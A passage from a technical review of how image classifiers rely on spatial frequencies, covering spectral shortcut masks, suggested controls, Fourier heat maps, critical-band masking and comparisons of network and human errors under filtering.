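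| Network | 5% of spectrum, TPR ≥ 0.1 | 5%, TPR ≥ 0.3 | 5%, TPR ≥ 0.6 | 5%, TPR ≥ 0.9 | 22% of spectrum, TPR ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 16 | 1 | 516 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 18 | 1 | 673 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 30 | 1 | 720 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 88 | 3 | 820 |

With 5% of the spectrum, every network recognised hundreds of classes far more often than the 0.1% expected from guessing, but strong shortcuts were rare. Only one to three classes reached a TPR of 0.9.

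The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the threshold and the size of the map. With 22% of the spectrum and a threshold of 0.1, all 1,000 classes count as subject to shortcuts for CCT and ViT-B. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio note that images with 22% of the spectrum look almost the same as the originals, apart from some artefacts, and retain enough information for classification. A network that recognises nearly unaltered images has not necessarily taken a shortcut, so meeting the criterion at that level is weak evidence of one.

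They describe CCT as the network most prone to shortcuts. It had the most shortcut classes at every threshold, but a network would also get this result if it tolerated missing frequencies better than the others. The criterion counts such tolerance as evidence of shortcuts, although other experiments treat it as robustness. Comparing the four networks on random masks of the same size would help to separate the two explanations.

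### Why shortcuts may help or harm

To see how shortcuts affect performance on other images, the researchers divided the classes into those with and without a shortcut at each threshold and compared the average TPRs of the two groups on whole images. Classes with shortcuts generally did better on:

- ordinary ImageNet photographs
- ImageNet-v2, which contains new photographs collected in the same way
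- photographs with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog
- photographs altered by a one-step adversarial attack.

When the researchers defined the groups using maps that kept 5% of the spectrum, the shortcut classes generally did worse than the other classes on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. With larger maps, the two groups did about equally well on renditions, although the shortcut classes' accuracy fell more from its level on ordinary photographs.

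Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio attribute the pattern to texture. Most of the shortcuts they found look like textures. New photographs preserve these textures and corrupted ones keep much of them, so a network that depends on them still does well. Cartoons often omit or replace them. A shortcut can therefore raise accuracy on one test of unfamiliar images and lower it on another, and the researchers recommend that future benchmarks account for this.

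The comparison does not establish that shortcuts cause the differences, though the explanation is plausible. The researchers sorted the classes by how well a network recognises filtered photographs, and the classes it recognises well are probably easier in general. A network would then also do better on new or corrupted photographs of those classes, even if shortcuts played no part. The result on renditions is harder to explain by ease alone, but it could arise because some classes really are defined by texture, and any classifier would find them harder to recognise in a cartoon.

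There is also very little data on the strongest shortcuts. At a threshold of 0.6, ResNet-18 had 16 shortcut classes among 1,000. If these were spread evenly, only about three would be among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. Comparing each shortcut class with another class of equal accuracy on ordinary photographs would be more informative than comparing group averages.

The method may also favour textures. A regular texture concentrates its energy at a few frequencies, while an object's outline spreads its energy across the spectrum. A search that can keep only 5% of the frequencies will therefore find textures more easily than outlines, whichever the network normally uses. This may partly explain why the shortcuts look like textures, although Burgert and colleagues, who weakened one kind of feature at a time, found that convolutional networks depended more on local shape.

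### When filtered images do better than whole ones

Some classes had a higher TPR after filtering than before. ResNet-18 recognised 33 of the 50 unfiltered test images of window screens (66%) and 47 of the filtered ones (94%). A similar change occurred on ImageNet-SCT, the set of renditions of related classes, where the correct answer for a tabby cat is "Siamese cat". The ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-10 gave this answer for 27% of unfiltered images of tabby cats and 89% of filtered ones.

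Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio infer that the networks rely predominantly on the frequencies in these maps, but for many of the images the rise in TPR is evidence against this. A whole image contains all the map's frequencies at their original strength. At least 14 images of window screens and at least 43 of 70 images of tabby cats were misclassified when whole and recognised after filtering, so the other frequencies in those images must have changed the network's answer. If the network had relied predominantly on the map's frequencies, adding the others should not have changed its answer so often.

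The networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly on resized ImageNet-10 photographs. A ResNet-50 recognised 60% of unfiltered hummingbird photographs as birds, and 86% after they were filtered with its map for birds.

The design of the search suggests another explanation, which the paper does not give. A search that tries thousands of masks and keeps those with the lowest loss may find masks that make the network predict a class whatever the photograph shows. For example, window screens are fine, regular meshes, and the few crossing gratings that a mask lets through can look like a mesh, so the network might classify any masked photograph as a window screen. The TPR would then be high even if the network recognised real window screens in another way.

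This effect is different from the luck involved in picking the best of many masks. Suppose every mask had a true TPR of 50%. With 50 images, the best of 2,000 masks would score about 74% by chance if their errors were independent. The real gain from luck would be smaller, because masks in the same search share many frequencies and affect the same images in similar ways. A lucky mask would score lower on new photographs of the same class. The researchers applied their maps to ImageNet-v2, where the shortcut classes again had higher TPRs than the others. But a mask that makes every photograph look like a mesh would also score well on new photographs of meshes.

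### Controls that could decide between the explanations

The most direct control is to apply the map for a class to images of all other classes and measure the false positive rate (FPR). Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio report true positive rates but give no FPRs in their main analysis or supplement. In 2023 tests by Wang and colleagues, one network labelled almost all filtered tabby cats as Siamese cats, but it also gave that label to three quarters of all other images.

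The ResNet-50's results on ImageNet-SCT also suggest that TPRs alone can mislead. When images were filtered with the map for trailer trucks, the network labeled only 8% of trailer trucks as trailer trucks, but it gave that label to 70% of fire trucks in cartoons, toys and other renditions. With the map for wagons, it labeled 6% of wagons and 51% of cars as wagons. If these maps contained the cues that the network uses for each class, it should have given the label to the original class at least as often as to the related one. The FPRs would show whether the network also labeled most other filtered renditions as trailer trucks or wagons.

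A low FPR for window screens would mean that the map preserves something that distinguishes them from other objects. A high FPR would be harder to interpret, because it could come from weak traces of the class's cue in other photographs or from a mask that makes any image resemble the class. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by using the map to filter random noise images with the same average energy at each frequency as photographs, but with random phases. If the network still classified these images as window screens, even though they contain no objects, the mask and the general distribution of energy would be enough to produce that classification.

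Another useful test would be to run the search with the wrong label, such as by looking for masks that make a network classify pictures of dogs as window screens. If the search succeeded almost as often with dogs as with real window screens, a successful mask would be weak evidence that the network relies on those frequencies. If it failed with dogs, the map for window screens would have to depend on something in the pictures of window screens.

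None of these controls measures how much the network uses the map's frequencies in whole images. To measure this, researchers could delete those frequencies from whole images, as Karantzas and colleagues did with their single-image masks, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall after deleting other sets with the same number of coefficients and the same energy. The test could underestimate the network's reliance on the deleted frequencies if redundant cues make up for them. Deleting frequencies could also disrupt the network, but the matched sets would cause similar disruption, so a clearly larger fall for the map would be good evidence that the network uses the map's frequencies.

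## Adding noise to chosen frequencies, and comparison with people

Researchers can keep the whole image and add noise at chosen frequencies. The noise may hide some information, but it doesn't remove it as filtering does. Psychologists have long tested human vision with this kind of noise, so researchers can also use it to compare networks with people directly.

### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues add a single grating to each test image $X$:

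$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a grating of frequency $(i,j)$ whose squared pixel values add up to 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. For each frequency, they measure the network's error rate on many images, then colour the corresponding point of the spectrum by that error to make a Fourier heat map.

The gratings had a strength of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If these strengths apply to each colour channel separately, the gratings raise and lower pixel values by up to 18% of their full range on CIFAR-10, which is easy to see, and by up to about 10% on ImageNet. On both datasets, ordinary networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Some gratings cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%, and stronger ones cut it to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable.

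Noise augmentation, which adds random noise to every pixel of the training images, and adversarial training both changed this pattern. Each made a CIFAR-10 network far more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest ones. When the researchers confined random noise to a 3 by 3 square of coefficients at the centre of the spectrum, the network trained with neither method had less than half the error rate of the other two. Similarly, noise augmentation raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% on images with shot noise, the grain typical of dim light, but lowered it from 82.3% to 57.0% on images with reduced contrast.

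### Why sensitivity differs from use

Yin and colleagues conclude that both training methods bias networks towards low-frequency information. A heat map measures sensitivity, however, and a network can be sensitive to a frequency that it does not use. Suppose a very simple network computes a score for a class by multiplying the strength $x_k$ of each frequency by a weight $w_k$ and adding up the results:

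$$s=\sum_k w_k x_k.$$

Frequency $k$ normally contributes $w_k x_k$ to the score. Adding a grating of strength $v$ at that frequency changes the score by $v\,w_k$, whatever the photograph contains. If photographs contain almost nothing at that frequency, training hardly affects $w_k$, which may keep a large random starting value. The network would then be very sensitive to the grating, even though the frequency barely affects its decisions on ordinary images.

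The power law makes this problem worse at high frequencies. In a typical photograph, a grating of 16 cycles has about a sixteenth of the amplitude of a grating of 1 cycle. Relative to what the photograph already contains at each frequency, an added grating of fixed strength is therefore about 16 times as large at 16 cycles as at 1 cycle. This may explain part of the high error away from the centre of a heat map.

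A network that tolerates noise at some frequencies will not necessarily tolerate other changes at those frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise whose average strength at each frequency matched that of fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency gratings, but in the thickest fog it classified 46.3% of images correctly, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network.

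Some models are about equally sensitive to low-frequency and high-frequency noise. *Same Answer, Different Representations* reports that random noise changed about half of vision-language models' answers, whether it contained only low frequencies, only high frequencies or all frequencies.

### Measuring sensitivity from gradients

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure sensitivity without altering any images. They start from the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient, $G(u,v)$, gives the corresponding rate for each frequency. The sensitivity at distance $k$ from the centre of the spectrum is that ring's share of the total:

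$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{\text{ring }k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{\text{all rings}}|G(u,v)|^2}.$$

One gradient calculation per image covers every frequency, whereas a heat map requires a separate test for each grating.

Averaged over 1,000 images, ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, low frequencies on SVHN and middle frequencies on ImageNet. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three. The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect the number of coefficients in each ring. The ring at radius 16 contains about 100 and the ring at radius 1 only eight, so a network equally sensitive to every grating would appear most sensitive to fairly high frequencies.

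A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Adding a visible grating or deleting a whole frequency band can alter the image too much for the gradient to predict the effect. Dividing by the total also hides how sensitive the network is overall. An image that the network classifies with near certainty has a gradient close to zero, but it counts as much in the average as an image that the network classifies with little certainty.

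Krishnamachari and colleagues also trained networks to favour chosen frequencies by penalising sensitivity to the others. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50s on unfiltered and low-pass images from CIFAR-10 and from 25 classes of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, radius 5 | ImageNet, unfiltered | ImageNet, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 18.6% | 84.6% | 54.2% |
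| Noise augmentation | 94.5% | 19.5% | 84.8% | 36.7% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 67.5% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Steered to low frequencies | 87.1% | 78.3% | 84.4% | 67.8% |
| Steered to high frequencies | 93.5% | 25.1% | 87.3% | 52.2% |

Steering a network towards low frequencies made it much more accurate on low-pass images, as expected if a network relies on the frequencies it is sensitive to. But the CIFAR-10 network steered towards high frequencies also did slightly better than the ordinary one when those frequencies were missing. Noise augmentation shifted sensitivity slightly towards low frequencies, yet it hardly helped on low-pass CIFAR-10 images and lowered accuracy on low-pass ImageNet images by 17.5 points. Sensitivity therefore does not reliably predict how well a network will do when a frequency band is missing.

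### Critical-band masking

Critical-band masking, an older method from the study of hearing and vision, measures how much noise an observer can tolerate in each frequency band. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used it to test 14 people and 76 networks on sorting ImageNet photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and chair.

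The researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20%, so that adding noise would not push pixel values out of range. Each noise band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The seven bands were centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and the noise had four strengths. For each band, the researchers found the strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the observer's sensitivity across the bands and used the curve's width at half its height as the observer's bandwidth.

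People had a bandwidth of 1.00 octave and were typically most sensitive to noise around 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for recognising letters and detecting gratings. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide as the human one, although the widest was almost six times as wide. The networks therefore made errors when noise was added at frequencies where it hardly affected people.

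The exact ratio depends on the method. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the test could hardly have detected a much narrower human band. An observer also counted as insensitive to a band if accuracy stayed above 50% under the strongest noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.16. Suppose it would take noise of 0.32 in some band to lower a person's accuracy to 50%, and a network is four times as sensitive at every frequency. The test would record no sensitivity for the person but a threshold of 0.08 for the network, so the network's band would look wider even though both had the same pattern of sensitivity.

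### Bandwidth, shape and adversarial attacks

Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias, which is the share of pictures with conflicting shape and texture that an observer classifies by shape. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, the centre of the band and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. The networks also differed in architecture and training data, so this correlation does not show that a narrower band causes a stronger shape bias.

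Among adversarially trained networks, the same three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but the more robust networks had wider bands. These networks were all ResNet-50s that differed only in the strength of the attacks used in training, so the training must have widened the band. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's band to match the human one might make the network more robust.

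Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks trained to make their internal signals resemble activity recorded in the human visual cortex, which made them more resistant to attack. To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, they computed attacks against it and measured how much of the attacks' energy fell at each frequency. Networks tended to be more robust when more of this energy fell between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98).

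They then steered new networks towards this band by scrambling the phases of all other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. This did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Steering networks towards low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, although it changed the attacks' spectra far more than training on brain activity had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more human-like features and not the main reason those features are robust to attacks.

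### Training from coarse to fine

Experiments with filtered images compare people and networks more directly. Babies see only coarse detail at first. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) tested whether a similar progression would help a network. They trained MobileNet, a small convolutional network, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes in three ways. Full training used only unfiltered images. Gradual training began with very blurred images and switched to a sharper set every 100 epochs. Mixed training followed the same progression but kept some of the blurred images in every later stage.

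They stated their cutoffs in cycles per degree of visual angle, assuming an image spans 60 degrees. The lowest, 0.1 cycles per degree, is therefore 6 cycles per image. The table gives the accuracy of two of the networks at the end of training.

| Test images | Full training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass, 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |
| Low-pass, 18 cycles per image | 21% | 48% |
| Low-pass, 30 cycles per image | 36% | 50% |
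| Low-pass, 48 cycles per image | 48% | 51% |
| Unfiltered | 60% | 51% |

The order of the images was not enough to produce the rise from 0% to 32%, although the paper's abstract attributes it to coarse-to-fine training. Gradual training also began with the most blurred images, yet accuracy on them fell to 0% as soon as the researchers switched to sharper ones. The sharper images still contained the same coarse detail, but Avberšek and colleagues suggest that the network suppressed it once finer detail made it redundant. Mixed training avoided the loss by keeping blurred images in the training set until the end, when they made up half of it. The researchers did not train a network on that final mixture from the start, so the coarse-to-fine order may have contributed nothing. Adding filtered copies to ordinary training had a similar effect in Yedla and Dubey's experiments.

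*FastDINOv2* (2025), a method for training DINOv2, also starts with coarse images. Its Fourier heat maps show that the resulting model makes far fewer errors than an ordinarily trained DINOv2 at low to middle frequencies, but more at some middle to high frequencies.

Avberšek and colleagues also showed 28 people filtered photographs from ten classes for 150 milliseconds each. At a cutoff of 6 cycles per image, people were almost three times as accurate as the network with full training, although they had not practised on blurred images. The network with mixed training was about 10% more accurate than people. At 18 cycles, people did almost as well as on unfiltered photographs, while the accuracy of the network with full training fell markedly.

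That result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the masking experiment. The filter at 18 cycles removes more than 90% of the amplitude at 28 cycles and above, the band where noise disturbs people most. People can therefore do without this band, at least when choosing among only ten classes. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that noise and filtering have given different results in people. The distinction between sensitivity and use evidently applies to human vision too.

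### Sorting animals from vehicles

*Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly* (De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 people with four convolutional networks on low-pass and high-pass images. The people and networks had to decide whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers took networks already trained on ImageNet, adapted them using 3,130 unfiltered pictures of animals and vehicles, and tested them on 576 others. People saw each test picture for 800 milliseconds. After filtering, the researchers stretched the brightness of every picture to the full range, so high-pass images were no longer faint.

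They estimated the cutoff at which each observer's accuracy reached 80%. The published thresholds appear to be powers of two, and the table converts them to cycles per image on that assumption. A lower cutoff is better for low-pass images because the observer needs less fine detail, while a higher cutoff is better for high-pass images because the observer needs less coarse detail.

| Observer | Low-pass | High-pass | Low-pass, whitened | High-pass, whitened |
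|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 65 | | |
| VGG-16 | 21 | 14 | 25 | 36 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 11 | 34 | 38 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 38 |
| AlexNet | 35 | 11 | 83 | 22 |

People did better than every network on both kinds of image, but the difference was much larger on high-pass images. People could still classify most images with everything below about 65 cycles removed, whereas the networks could do so only up to cutoffs of 11 to 14 cycles. This is the opposite of the common view that networks use fine detail people cannot see. However, these networks had never trained on high-pass images, so they may have failed because the unfamiliar input disrupted them.

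De Cesarei and colleagues suspected that the networks did badly because fine detail is so faint in the photographs they learn from. Early human vision is thought to amplify this detail. To imitate that, the researchers "whitened" the pictures used to adapt and test the networks, boosting high frequencies until all frequencies had similar strength. Whitening considerably narrowed the gap on high-pass images but made the networks somewhat worse on low-pass ones. It had little effect on pictures with scrambled phases, so it had not simply made every task easier. The networks' original difficulty with fine detail therefore came at least partly from its low contrast and not from a basic inability to process it.

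### Blurred images and human-like errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different images. Wolff and colleagues compared errors with a measure called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

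The blurring test described earlier used a benchmark of pictures that people had already classified. The table compares the large CLIP model from that test with people and with Imagen, an image generator adapted for classification.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
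| CLIP, blurred with $\sigma=2.5$ pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |

Earlier researchers had suggested that Imagen's errors resembled people's because it had learned to generate images. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which acts as a low-pass filter. The same reduction gave CLIP a higher error consistency with people than Imagen had. Blurring also raised error consistency for most of the other networks they tested, up to a point. They then used optimisation to design a filter, which also kept mainly low frequencies and reached an error consistency of 0.38, though they fitted and tested it on the same images.

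The proposed explanation is based on contrast sensitivity, which is 1 divided by the lowest contrast at which a person can detect a grating. With unlimited viewing time, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies. When an image appears only briefly, sensitivity shifts towards low frequencies. People in the benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further processing. The Gaussian blur that best matched human sensitivity at 200 milliseconds also had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels. Using the human sensitivity curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365.

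This agreement between two separate calculations supports the explanation, but the blur also lowered the network's accuracy to exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues note that error consistency can be high only if two observers have similar accuracies, so some of the improvement may come from the matched accuracy. High-pass filtering produced no such improvement, but it also reduced accuracy drastically. A fairer control would be another distortion that lowered accuracy to 72%.

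The explanation also assumes that an unblurred network receives roughly what a person sees with more time, but networks vary in this respect. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) showed faint noise patterns to eight open models that answer questions about images, and asked whether a pattern was present. The models' sensitivity curves correlated with the human curve at between 0.31 and 0.86, and no model matched the human curve in both shape and height. The results also changed with the wording of the question.

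The evidence does not show that people always rely on coarse detail. A blur of 2.5 pixels leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56, so it removes most of the band that mattered most to people in the masking experiment. Viewing time may explain part of the difference, since people in that experiment had unlimited time. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, partly because people then make fewer errors and their remaining errors are more random.

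### Is fine detail invisible to people?

Yin and colleagues describe the features in their high-pass images as nearly invisible to humans, which is fair at the images' original contrast. Raising the contrast can make faint features visible, but it can't make up for a lack of recognisable content. Krishnamachari and colleagues report that such images are hard to recognise even with increased contrast, whereas De Cesarei and colleagues' participants could sort high-pass pictures of animals and vehicles once the contrast was high enough.

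Networks also depend on contrast. In the masking experiment, the researchers normally rescaled the low-contrast photographs to match the average and spread of ImageNet pixels before testing the networks. Without this step, only 20 of the 76 networks classified more than half of the noise-free photographs correctly. Comparing networks given rescaled images with people shown the faint originals therefore tests a different ability in each.

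Viewing distance matters because human vision depends on cycles per degree, not cycles per image. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues put the peak of human sensitivity at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree. A grating with 60 cycles across a picture has 20 cycles per degree if the picture spans 3 degrees, as in Wolff and colleagues' benchmark. If the viewer moves closer until the picture spans 10 degrees, the same grating has 6 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. Avberšek and colleagues could not control viewing distance because they tested people online.

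Wang, Wu and colleagues' assumption that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image is therefore too strong as a general description of human vision. It would be more accurate to say that people find high-pass images hard to recognise at the original contrast and a normal viewing distance. Even that doesn't account for differences in practice, since Yin and colleagues' network learned from more than a million labelled high-pass images, while De Cesarei and colleagues' participants practised on nine filtered pictures.
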